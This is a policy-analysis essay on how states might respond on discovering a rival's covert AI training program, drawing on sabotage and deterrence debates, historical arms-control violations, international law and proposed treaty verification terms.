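Wildeford and Delaney object that sabotage is far less certain than nuclear retaliation to hurt its target, since the victim can rebuild a data center or move its training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because states would disable a project before it could threaten them, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear program. The reply answers some objections, such as the difficulty of knowing who carried out an attack. But it makes the fifth premise more important, because a threat to disable a program depends on the attacker's ability to disable it, whereas a threat to retaliate can deter even if retaliation achieves nothing else.

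The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that even a credible threat of attack would stop a determined state, because the state would lose its program whether it gave in or ignored the threat and was attacked. Iklé saw the same weakness in restorative measures.

In the earlier game, an attack ended the violator's program and lowered its payoff by a further 5, and a chance of attack of about 53 percent was enough to deter cheating. If an attack only ended the program, the chance would have to be above 80 percent.

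Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be useful even against a state that ignored it. Gradual escalation would show how seriously others took the project. It might also push the state toward less dangerous research methods, and would force it to spend money on protection. If the state fortified its data centers and refused to talk, its rivals would know its intentions and could "justifiably consider sober next steps." Hendrycks and Khoja do not specify these steps, but they presumably include the additional penalty that would make cheating unprofitable and carry most of the danger of a larger war.

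A violator with nuclear weapons can also make its own threats. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They suggest that the United States could reject MAIM by threatening massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects and making those projects harder to find and hit. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney call this approach risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits.

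In a later review for IAPS, Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the argument, assuming that the United States leads and China is the potential attacker. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance of attacks that delay American development by at least six months. If those attacks happen, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The probability of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent.

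Delaney's second figure is the relevant one for the fifth premise, but it covers both whether China would dare to attack and whether the attack would work. The injured state in the example needs a delay of only four months, which makes its task easier than the one Delaney had in mind. But he was thinking of known American data centers, which are easier to find than a covert program. The IAPS review also mentions that sabotage might reduce a gain the violator has already made. If the attacker has tampered with a model, or merely claims that it has, the owner may not trust that model with anything important.

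Frelinger and Mueller propose a more resilient AI industry, which is almost the opposite of MAIM. If attacks on the industry achieved little, the fifth premise would be false and the motive for preventive war would disappear, but a violator would also have less to fear from cheating. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend leaving data centers exposed, which preserves the threat against cheaters but leaves some risk that a state will have to carry it out. The better choice depends on whether the parties to an agreement worry more about a secret program or a mistaken attack.

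### When leaders would be tempted

Burdette and Demelash of RAND set out the conditions for an attack more systematically in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. As the newsletter Import AI quotes them, leaders are most tempted to attack when they expect a sharp loss of relative power, fear that an enemy will exploit it, and think force would prevent the decline without unacceptable consequences. AI would create this pressure if leaders believed it would transform the balance of power.

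Discovering a covert program makes the rival look more hostile and may make the expected shift in power look larger, but it does not make force more effective. A program discovered late is also a worse target than one discovered early. A government can easily let its anger at the deception lead it to overestimate an attack's chances of success.

Import AI interprets the framework to mean that a state is more likely to attack if it is in the lead and thinks the technology is immensely powerful. That makes sense, because a leader that delays its rival keeps its lead, while a state that is behind gains only time. The injured state is by definition behind in the forbidden capability, but if its AI industry is stronger overall, it can make better use of a few months' delay and so may be more tempted to attack.

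### The argument over Chinese data centers

This became a public argument in the late summer of 2026. Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security. The report recommends that the United States use a scenario exercise to work out in what circumstances and how it might keep China from building AGI, and that it prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

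*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the report's observation that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." But according to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, Stokes calls bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, while he thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The report expresses doubt that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would first have to turn it into wealth and military power.

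William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called the idea of striking Chinese data centers extremely reckless. He objected to attacking them over what China might or might not do with them later, and warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, reports his remarks and adds that competition in technology is no reason to declare war. It accuses Stokes of using a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacks on civilian infrastructure.

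Hartung's objection would be somewhat weaker if China had signed an agreement and the United States had caught it training a forbidden model. There would be less doubt about what the data centers were for, and the United States would have a better case to make to its allies. But the breach would not make the weights easier to find or reduce the risk of nuclear war.

Unlike bombing, theft can still work after training ends, an advantage the debate has mostly overlooked. If the injured state steals the finished model and has enough chips to run it, it matches the violator without destroying anything. A defender of MAIM, replying under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, counts theft as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to. Stokes is less sure of American abilities because US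 intelligence has for decades not been organized to steal technology, as 华侨网 reports.

### Attacks on nuclear programs

No state has attacked an AI program to stop a power shift, so the closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programs. In a 2010 statistical study, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons between 1941 and 2000. They found that states were more likely to do either if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policies. The expected consequences for the attacker seemed to matter surprisingly little. But because the targets had no nuclear weapons, the worst possible consequence, nuclear retaliation, was missing from most of the evidence.

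The most disputed case is from June 1981, when Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French engineers and international inspectors would have made it hard to misuse. In her account, Iraq's weapons effort had been hesitant, and the attack made it determined and secret. According to an often-quoted estimate, the program grew from about 400 scientists to about 7,000.

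Defenders of the attack reply that it closed off the plutonium route and left Iraq with uranium enrichment, which was slower. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began ten years later. Both sides may be right, since the attack destroyed a facility and also strengthened Saddam Hussein's wish to replace it. Iraq's defeat in 1991 and the inspections that followed ended the program. If an injured state bombed a few secret data centers, a government that had been hedging could react similarly and put its whole AI industry to work on the forbidden capability.

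The attack on Syria in September 2007 is the best case for force. Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor at al-Kibar that Syria had secretly built with North Korean help and had not yet started. Syria denied that it was a reactor, cleared the site and did not retaliate. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the attack until 2018, which made it easier for President Assad not to respond. Syria is not known to have built another reactor. But it had depended on foreign help for a single large building, and within four years it was in a civil war. A great power with its own engineers would be harder to discourage from rebuilding.

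Iran's nuclear program was larger and more dispersed. Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz around 2010, may have ruined about 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran did not go to war over the attack, but it replaced the machines and later installed many more. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert attacks on AI projects to Stuxnet.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed some of its nuclear scientists. On June 22 the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and a complex near Isfahan. President Trump said the sites had been obliterated. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by months, while the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years. Both estimates came from the U.S. government and covered the same damage, but they differ enough to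 change the judgment of whether an attack was worth making.

The Iranian case also shows that damaging a program may not remove what it has already produced. Before the war, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. The attack badly damaged Iran's ability to make more, but inspectors could not confirm afterwards what had happened to the existing stock. The attack also led Iran to suspend its cooperation with the IAEA in July, which left the outside world knowing much less about the program. Copied AI model weights would be even harder to account for than uranium.

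Less than nine months after the ceasefire, Iran was again at war with the United States and Israel, and data centers were among the targets. An article from Georgia Tech describes a missile strike, apparently American or Israeli, on a data center of Iran's state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran on March 11, 2026. Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai on April 2. These strikes show that governments will bomb data centers in a war that has already begun. They were not attempts to stop anyone from training a model, so they don't show how long such an attempt would delay training.

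### From weaker states to a nuclear-armed rival

Some of the results in these cases had engineering causes, so they should apply to a great power as well. Attackers can destroy buildings more reliably than products or knowledge, and they may have trouble finding out how much they destroyed. A great power would probably recover faster than Iraq or Iran did, because it has more money and more engineers. But an AI program has weak points that a nuclear program lacks. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Without new chips, a violator would be slow to rebuild, unless it already had plenty in its declared data centers.

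The lack of severe retaliation is much less likely to carry over. Iraq could do little about Osirak because it was already fighting Iran, and Syria chose to do nothing. Governments have been more careful when the target might respond with nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s and asked the Soviet Union about joint action, but decided against it before China tested its first bomb in October 1964. In 1969, after border clashes with China, Soviet officials asked how Washington would react if they attacked Chinese nuclear sites. China had only a small arsenal by then. The Soviet Union did not attack, though its reasons probably also included American disapproval and the risk of a long war with a very large country.

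Nuclear weapons do not make a state immune to attack. Iraq fired missiles toward Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1991. In May 2025 India and Pakistan bombed each other's air bases and stopped after four days, and a few weeks later Ukraine damaged Russian bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. These attacks did not lead to nuclear war, but they also did not threaten to take away anything the target's leaders believed would decide the future balance of power. An injured state might see its strike on a few data centers as limited, while the violator might see it as the start of a campaign to keep it permanently weaker.

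Delay is a more practical aim against a weak state because the attacker can strike again. The United States and Israel could attack Iran again, whatever their other reasons for doing so. Against a nuclear rival, each attack would risk nuclear war. If that risk were 5 percent per attack, four attacks would carry a combined risk of about 19 percent. Covert sabotage would lower the risk of each attempt, but the injured state might not know whether the sabotage had worked until the violator used its new capability.

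## What states have done on catching a violator

Governments that caught a rival breaking an arms agreement have usually done something other than attack or give way. Well-documented examples include Germany's rearmament in the 1930s, the Soviet biological weapons program, North Korea's nuclear program and a banned Russian missile. In each case the violation was well advanced before the injured states responded.

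### German rearmament, 1933 to 1936

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, abolished the air force and kept German troops out of the Rhineland, the region next to France. Germany evaded these terms long before Hitler took power in 1933. From the mid-1920s it trained pilots at Lipetsk in Russia, beyond the reach of Allied inspectors, and paid for the base by padding the Defense Ministry's ordinary budget. The inspectors left Germany in January 1927. As Gordon (2018) recounts in *Long-Term Deception*, they wrote in their final report that Germany had never intended to disarm, but they gave no conclusive proof and the report had little effect in London or Paris.

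Hitler ended most of the secrecy himself in March 1935, when he announced that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription to build an army of 36 divisions. Correll (2014), in *The Semi-Secret Birth of the Luftwaffe*, counts about 1,800 German aircraft at the start of that year, only 620 of them bombers or fighters. German factories had built 36 aircraft in 1932 and would build 5,606 in 1937, so most of the shift in air power was still to come.

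In theory, this should have given Britain and France a strong motive to fight soon. But Germany, after hiding its strength for 15 years, had begun to exaggerate it, which can protect a violator whose program is unfinished. Hitler told British visitors that his air force already equaled theirs, a claim that depended on counting unarmed trainers. The Luftwaffe repainted transport planes to look like new bombers and flew them in mass displays, alongside fighters that did not yet have suitable weapons. According to Gordon, British estimates of German air power went from too low to too high within months, which may have made politicians more reluctant to consider force.

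Historians disagree about whether Poland's leader, Józef Piłsudski, sounded out France about a preventive war against Germany in 1933. Poland signed a non-aggression pact with Germany in January 1934. Britain, France and Italy jointly condemned German rearmament at Stresa in April 1935, and France allied with the Soviet Union the next month. In June Britain signed a separate agreement with Germany that let the German navy grow to 35 percent of the British navy's tonnage.

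On March 7, 1936, German troops entered the Rhineland. Only three battalions crossed to the west bank of the Rhine, but French generals greatly overestimated the force and told their government that driving it out would require mobilization and might mean a long war. Britain did not want to fight, and France did not act alone.

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that Britain was mainly buying time to rearm. They distinguish this from appeasement meant to settle a rival's grievances for good or to free a state to face a more dangerous enemy. On their account, British leaders understood the Nazi threat and expected a war eventually. These leaders thought the balance of power had already shifted toward Germany by 1936 and that British rearmament would reverse it by the end of the decade. A state with those beliefs does better by waiting than by fighting, as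 the model of a temporary lead showed.

The interpretation is contested, and Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009) continued the debate in *Correspondence*. One difficulty is that Neville Chamberlain, who became prime minister in 1937, seems to have hoped for a lasting settlement, and he limited rearmament to what he thought the economy could bear.

If the aim was to buy time, the results were mixed, because delay helps an injured state only if it can use the time better than the violator can. By the summer of 1940 Britain had the radar stations and modern fighters it had lacked in 1936, and it defeated the German air offensive. But Germany had used the same years to build its forces and take over Austria and Czechoslovakia, including the Czech arms industry, and France had already fallen.

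### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons at about the time it decided to build a new generation of them. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes how Soviet scientists used genetic engineering to try to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization. The whole program included five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

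An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 had made Western governments suspicious, but they lacked evidence strong enough to move their leaders until late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The program was about 17 years old by then.

The Soviet biological weapons program had hardly changed the balance of power, because each superpower could already destroy the other with nuclear weapons. The United States had ended its own offensive biological program in 1969 and did not restart it. It also had a good deal to lose from a public quarrel, because the Berlin Wall fell about two weeks after Pasechnik's defection and the United States wanted Soviet cooperation over the future of Germany.

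The American and British governments therefore complained in private. Hoffman (2010) reports in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* that President Bush did not mention the program when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in December 1989. On May 14, 1990, the two countries' ambassadors delivered a formal protest in Moscow. A few days later, Secretary of State James Baker handed the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper on the subject during a drive to a monastery. Bush raised it with Gorbachev at Camp David in June.

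Soviet records that Hoffman obtained show that this achieved little at first. The day after the ambassadors' protest, the Politburo member in charge of military industry sent Gorbachev a misleading account of the program. In August, Shevardnadze told Baker that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons, using talking points that a group of officials had drafted for him. If officials are lying to their president, a rival who appeals to him in private may reach someone who does not know the facts.

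Western experts first visited Soviet sites in January 1991, 14 months after Pasechnik's defection. The British microbiologist David Kelly, who took part in every visit, explains in *Verification Yearbook 2002* (Kelly 2002) that the long negotiations beforehand gave the Soviet side time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one institute, the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Pasechnik's institute, they said that milling machines were for grinding salt. The Soviet side insisted on visiting American sites in return, and when its visitors saw derelict equipment from before 1969, they accused the United States of keeping a capability in reserve.

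Russian President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the offensive program to stop. That September, Russia agreed to let American and British teams visit any non-military biological site at any time, but it never opened its military sites. The process ended with a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the United States did not answer.

Kelly thought the hardest task was keeping politicians interested when other disputes with Russia looked easier to resolve. Iklé had predicted this kind of neglect in 1961. The process also made future agreements harder to reach. The drug company Pfizer was so worried about commercial secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before it would admit Russian visitors. In 2001 the United States rejected a verification protocol for the convention, partly because of the drug industry's hostility after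 the visits.

Private pressure had some effect. Russia dismantled some facilities and converted others, though Kelly could not tell how much of this was due to the visits and how much to Russia's economic collapse. Zilinskas writes that parts of the program have survived, and that Russian officials under Vladimir Putin again claim it was purely defensive.

### North Korea's two hidden programs

North Korea had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbade it to build nuclear weapons. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, obtaining about 90 grams. The inspectors' chemical analysis suggested that it had done so at least three times, and American intelligence agencies thought it might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites in early 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the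 treaty. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

In May 1994 North Korea began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods contained enough plutonium for perhaps five or six more bombs, so most of the shift in power was still to come. President Clinton's advisers considered bombing the site. Secretary of Defense William Perry thought an attack could destroy it, but American commanders expected a second Korean war to cause hundreds of thousands of military casualties in its first three months. The administration instead sought UN sanctions and prepared to send reinforcements to South Korea. In June former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, where Kim Il Sung agreed to freeze the program while the two governments talked.

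That October they signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would keep its plutonium program frozen under inspection, and a US-led consortium would supply fuel oil and build two reactors less suited to making weapons. The political scientist Leon Sigal thinks Washington could have reached a deal earlier. He notes in *Verification Yearbook 2002* that North Korea had offered to trade away its Yongbyon reactor in May 1992 and had separated no plutonium there since 1991, although it could have unloaded the reactor at any time. In his view it was playing "tit for tat," cooperating when the United States cooperated and retaliating when it did not. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, gave sanctions much of the credit, according to Roberts. Both explanations could be right if North Korea wanted better relations and also feared what would happen without them.

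By 2002 American intelligence had concluded that North Korea was secretly buying equipment to enrich uranium, which would give it a second route to the bomb. An American envoy confronted North Korean officials in October. The Americans said the officials had admitted to the program, but North Korea denied that they had. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and began extracting plutonium from the 8,000 rods. The Bush administration said it had not ruled out force, but it was about to invade Iraq, and South Korea strongly opposed an attack. Six governments then held talks over several years. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on October 9, 2006.

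The 1994 bargain froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years, though people who regard it as a failure point to that test. North Korea also never finished two larger reactors that might have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. Few air strikes could be expected to cause as long a delay. The events of 2002 also show that ending an agreement to punish a violation can be dangerous. The uranium program was probably years from producing a bomb, and the American response released North Korea from the limits on its plutonium, which was ready to use. (The suspicion that North Korea wanted an enrichment plant was correct, since it showed a modern one to a visiting American scientist in 2010.) Canceling an AI agreement over a secret data center could free the violator to use its declared ones, as an open attack could.

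### Russia's banned missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Russia developed one anyway, a cruise missile called the 9M729. The treaty allowed a state to test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, and American intelligence officials said Russia used this rule to disguise its tests. They said it first flew the 9M729 to a prohibited range from a fixed launcher, then to a shorter range from a mobile one, so that each test might look legal by itself.

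The United States raised the matter privately in 2013, publicly accused Russia in July 2014, and concluded by 2017 that Russia had begun deploying the missile. Russia replied that the missile's range was just under 500 kilometers, and in turn accused the United States over its missile defense launchers in Romania.

Russia's violation of the INF Treaty gave it only a modest advantage, because it could already hit the same European targets with missiles from ships and aircraft. In *No Losers*, Perkovich suggests that a state may cheat when the military balance has shifted against it since it signed, and that Russia may have seen the treaty this way. Russia had complained that the treaty stopped it from building missiles that China was free to build. Perkovich does not excuse the deception, but his point implies that adjusting an agreement from time to time may remove a reason to break it.

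The Obama administration tried talks with Russia. In 2017, under President Trump, Congress funded research on an American missile of the same class. The INF Treaty allowed such research but not flight tests. NATO's members agreed in December 2018 that Russia was in violation. The United States left the treaty on August 2, 2019, and tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later. The United States had at least begun to match the violation, but Russia kept its missile, the 9M729, and was now free to build more. In 2025, Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine.

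In 1983, American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk whose location violated the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar. A radar of that size is easy to find, and a government can't keep a hidden copy after dismantling it.

### How long the alternatives took

Between them, these governments built up their own forces, sought allies, imposed sanctions, renegotiated, withdrew from agreements and sometimes tolerated the violation. Many of these responses took years.

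| Response | Example | Time it took | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint condemnation by allies | Stresa, 1935 | Four weeks after Germany announced conscription | The front collapsed within months |
| Interim freeze | North Korea, June 1994 | A few days of talks, after more than a year of crisis | The freeze lasted until 2002 |
| New bargain | Agreed Framework, October 1994 | 19 months after North Korea's notice of withdrawal | The same freeze, in a fuller agreement |
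| Private pressure | Soviet biological weapons | 14 months from the defection to the first visits | Partial disclosure |
| Withdrawal | INF Treaty, 2019 | Five years after the public accusation | Both sides were free to build |
| Late matching | British air defenses | About four years after the Rhineland crisis | Ready in 1940, after France had fallen |
| UN sanctions | North Korea, from 2006 | Still in place after two decades | North Korea kept its weapons |

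In the month-18 example, the injured state has three months to decide. Late matching would take too long by definition. Governments can impose sanctions within days, but a violator that expects a great advantage in six months can endure them until then. If the injured state withdraws from the agreement, it can join the race, but it will lose by four months.

Allies can act quickly if they believe the accusation and feel threatened by the violation, but either condition can fail. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern members of the NPT took little interest in North Korea's cheating, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's. He also thinks American credibility suffered after the Reagan administration failed to prove its "Yellow Rain" allegations that the Soviet Union and its proxies had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. A government with a weak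 record would have to spend some of its three months persuading others to look at the evidence.

The freeze of June 1994 is the most useful precedent for AI. It only stopped North Korea's nuclear program from advancing and left the hard questions about the program's past to later talks. A four-month freeze would be enough in the month-18 example. But North Korea's freeze was easy to check because IAEA inspectors were still at Yongbyon and could count the fuel rods in the cooling pond. An AI freeze could work almost as quickly only if monitors were already in the violator's data centers and knew where the secret ones were.

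The quickest response is to tolerate the violation, and in practice the United States tolerated both the Soviet biological program and the Russian missile for years. It could do so without giving in because neither one let Moscow dictate terms.

### Cases missing from the record

None of these four violators suffered a preventive attack, but that is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. If 30 percent of late discoveries led to one, four cases picked at random would still include none 24 percent of the time (0.7^4 ≈ 0.24). These four are also skewed toward cases without attacks, because the interesting diplomacy takes place when nobody attacks. Adding the attack on al-Kibar or the invasion of Iraq would make force look much more common.

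The known cases also leave out violations that nobody discovered. The Soviet program might have stayed hidden for many more years if Pasechnik had not defected. A state skilled enough to hide its violation is also likely to be able to complete its program, so the known cases probably overstate how often the states it cheated have time to respond.

The sample offers the least evidence about situations in which all five premises hold. The power shift was small in the Soviet and Russian cases. North Korea was far weaker than the United States, but the prospect of casualties in South Korea still discouraged an attack. Germany's case comes closest to satisfying the premises, and its neighbors' restraint ended in a far worse war than they had feared in 1936. But nobody could be sure of that outcome at the time, and Britain and France did not have to worry about nuclear retaliation.

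### What a breach permits in law

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets a party to a two-state treaty suspend or end it if the other party commits a "material breach." A material breach is either a rejection of the treaty without a legal excuse or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. A secret training run far above an agreed limit would almost certainly qualify, while a late report to inspectors probably would not. If the treaty has many parties, one that is especially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes the position of every party, any innocent party may suspend its own obligations. This last rule suits disarmament treaties well.

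The convention normally requires three months' notice, during which the other side can object, but makes an exception for "special urgency." An AI agreement might need that exception, because the injured state in the example has only three months. China has joined the convention. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed. In February 2019, the United States declared Russia in material breach of the INF Treaty and suspended its own obligations. It also gave six months' notice under the treaty's exit clause, which provided a second legal ground for leaving.

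The injured state may also take countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that the law excuses as a response to another state's wrong. Under conditions the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, countermeasures must be proportionate, must aim to make the violator comply rather than to punish it, and should be reversible where possible. A state might freeze the violator's government assets or suspend a trade agreement. In a 1978 arbitration over air routes, the tribunal accepted an American move to suspend some French flights after France had blocked an American airline's service to Paris.

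Countermeasures may not include force, because the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force between states, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force, unless a violator with a veto blocks it. A state can also defend itself "if an armed attack occurs" (Article 51).

A breach of an AI agreement does not fit either exception. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that states are free to arm as they choose except where they have accepted limits. Exceeding an accepted limit breaks the agreement but is not an attack on another state. Ending the agreement frees the injured state to build what it likes, as it could before signing, but gives it no right to bomb its rival's data centers.

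The same rules make threatening an attack legally doubtful. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the court reasoned that if a use of force would be illegal, declaring a readiness to use that force is illegal too. A government that publicly promises to bomb any forbidden training run might therefore be breaking the Charter before anyone cheats.

Covert methods are harder to classify. The Tallinn Manual, an unofficial guide to the law of cyber operations, treats the Stuxnet attack on Iran as a use of force but records disagreement among its experts over whether it was an armed attack. International law has no general ban on espionage, so stealing a copy of the violator's model would probably be easier to justify legally than destroying the computers that run it.

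### The case for anticipatory force

Many lawyers think a state may defend itself before it is attacked. They rely on an incident in 1837, when British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American ship that was supplying rebels in Canada. Secretary of State Daniel Webster later wrote that such an act required a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." This test allows a preemptive attack only in narrow circumstances, and an injured state that still has three months to deliberate would not meet it.

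Defenders of a broader right reply that the test suited an age when a state could see an army gathering at its border. If a weapon gives no warning and allows no defense, they argue, the important question is whether the threatened state will have another chance to stop it. The philosopher Michael Walzer took a related position in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), allowing a state to strike first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger.

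The best legal and moral case for attacking a covert AI program is self-defense. A broad doctrine of self-defense might cover an attack if the injured state had good reason to think that the violator would use a decisive advantage to destroy it, and could see no later chance to prevent this. The deception strengthens the case somewhat, because a secret breach is evidence about the violator's intentions. But a state can break an agreement out of fear or greed without planning to attack anyone. And in the bargaining theory of war, the injured state often fights to avoid a worse peace, which even Walzer's standard would not accept as a reason to start a war.

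The violator could also invoke the broader doctrine. Once it knew that the injured state was preparing to strike, it could say that its own last chance to defend itself was about to pass. A UN panel on security threats argued in 2004 that allowing one state to act preventively would allow all states to do so. It said a government with good evidence should take it to the Security Council, though this would be of little use if the violator had a veto there.

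Governments have not consistently applied the rules against preventive attack. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Osirak in 1981, but few governments protested when Israel bombed al-Kibar in 2007. A state that attacked a covert AI program might also escape condemnation if its evidence was convincing and the violator had few allies.

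## Agreement terms that make late discovery less dangerous

Several of the five premises depend on what governments decide when they draft an agreement, including how inspectors look for secret work, how far the limits lie below a dangerous level of capability, and what each side may keep in reserve. With the right terms, a state that catches its rival cheating might never have to choose between accepting the violation and attacking.

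The most detailed text so far is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to control it. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, with a technical body under it. The draft would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations, and the technical body would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

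### Finding the program sooner

A state that suspects a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. If the Council approved, the host country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors, and officials could meanwhile watch the site and search anyone leaving it. A violator could hardly move 5,000 chips out of a watched building in a day, though it could erase records and send copies of the weights elsewhere. The Council acts only by consensus, which is a serious weakness because the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. The draft partly compensates by letting each of them run a separate verification effort and by sharing everything the technical body learns with both.

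The draft also tries to make it safer for insiders to talk. Governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and punishing a whistleblower would violate the agreement. Suppose 500 people know about a covert program, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of reporting it in any month. There is about a 55 percent chance that at least one of them reports it within 16 months. If protection tripled each person's monthly chance, that figure would rise to about 91 percent. But the Soviet biological weapons program employed far more people and still ran for about 17 years before Pasechnik defected, so the chance per person can be very low in a police state.

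Monitors could also track researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, perhaps a few hundred of whom are critical. If dozens of them suddenly stopped publishing or changed employers, a rival might notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that American and British work on nuclear fission had vanished from the journals, and correctly inferred that it had become secret.

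Governments can start on much of this before they agree to any limits. In a 2025 paper on AI governance, Barnett and Scher propose an "off switch," meaning the technical, legal and institutional tools to halt dangerous AI development. Much of it consists of tracking chips and monitoring large data centers. IFP, an American technology policy think tank, recommends building one fully verifiable data center as a demonstration. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring AI computing without the other side's cooperation. Governments could still use these methods if a violator expelled inspectors, and no state would have to reveal its military secrets.

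### Setting the limit far below the danger

If the limit is just below the dangerous level, a violator can do most of its work legally and hide only the last part. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^27 operations to train. A violator using 100,000 H100 chips at half their rated speed would need nearly eight months. With a limit of 5 × 10^26, it could do the first half in a declared data center and would have to hide the rest for less than four months. With the draft's limit of 10^24, it would be in breach after about six hours and have to keep almost the whole run secret.

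The draft applies the same idea to hardware. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Running at half speed, 16 H100s would take two weeks to reach the level where monitoring starts and four years to reach the prohibited level.

This margin shrinks as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so a limit set 1,000 times below the danger would lose its margin in a little over six years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. The draft therefore also restricts research. In an emergency, it lets the head of the technical body tighten the limits immediately, for up to 30 days, without the Council's approval.

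A violator could start from a powerful model that already exists. The draft limits further training of existing models to 10^23 operations, but a single hidden site of 5,000 H100s would exceed that limit in about 11 hours. Scher and colleagues warn that governments need to stop AI development before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would also have to control who runs it, which requires more intrusive monitoring.

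### Keeping the means to match

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, without signing a treaty. On September 1, 1961, the Soviet Union began a long series of tests that it had prepared in secret. The United States tested underground two weeks later but was not ready for its main atmospheric series until the following April. When it signed a treaty in 1963 banning atmospheric tests, its military leaders insisted on staying ready to resume them promptly, and it maintained test facilities in the Pacific for years.

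For AI, standby capacity would mean chips, electricity and trained staff that a state could quickly turn to forbidden work if its rival cheated. In the meantime, the staff might do permitted research and practice restarting.

Suppose a covert program needs T months from its start to reach a usable advantage, and the injured state needs m months to match it. The injured state can match it in time if it discovers the program by month T − m. In the earlier example, that deadline was month 24 − 10 = 14, but discovery came in month 18. If better monitoring brings discovery forward by two months and standby capacity cuts the time needed to match the program by three, discovery comes in month 16, before the new deadline of month 24 − 7 = 17.

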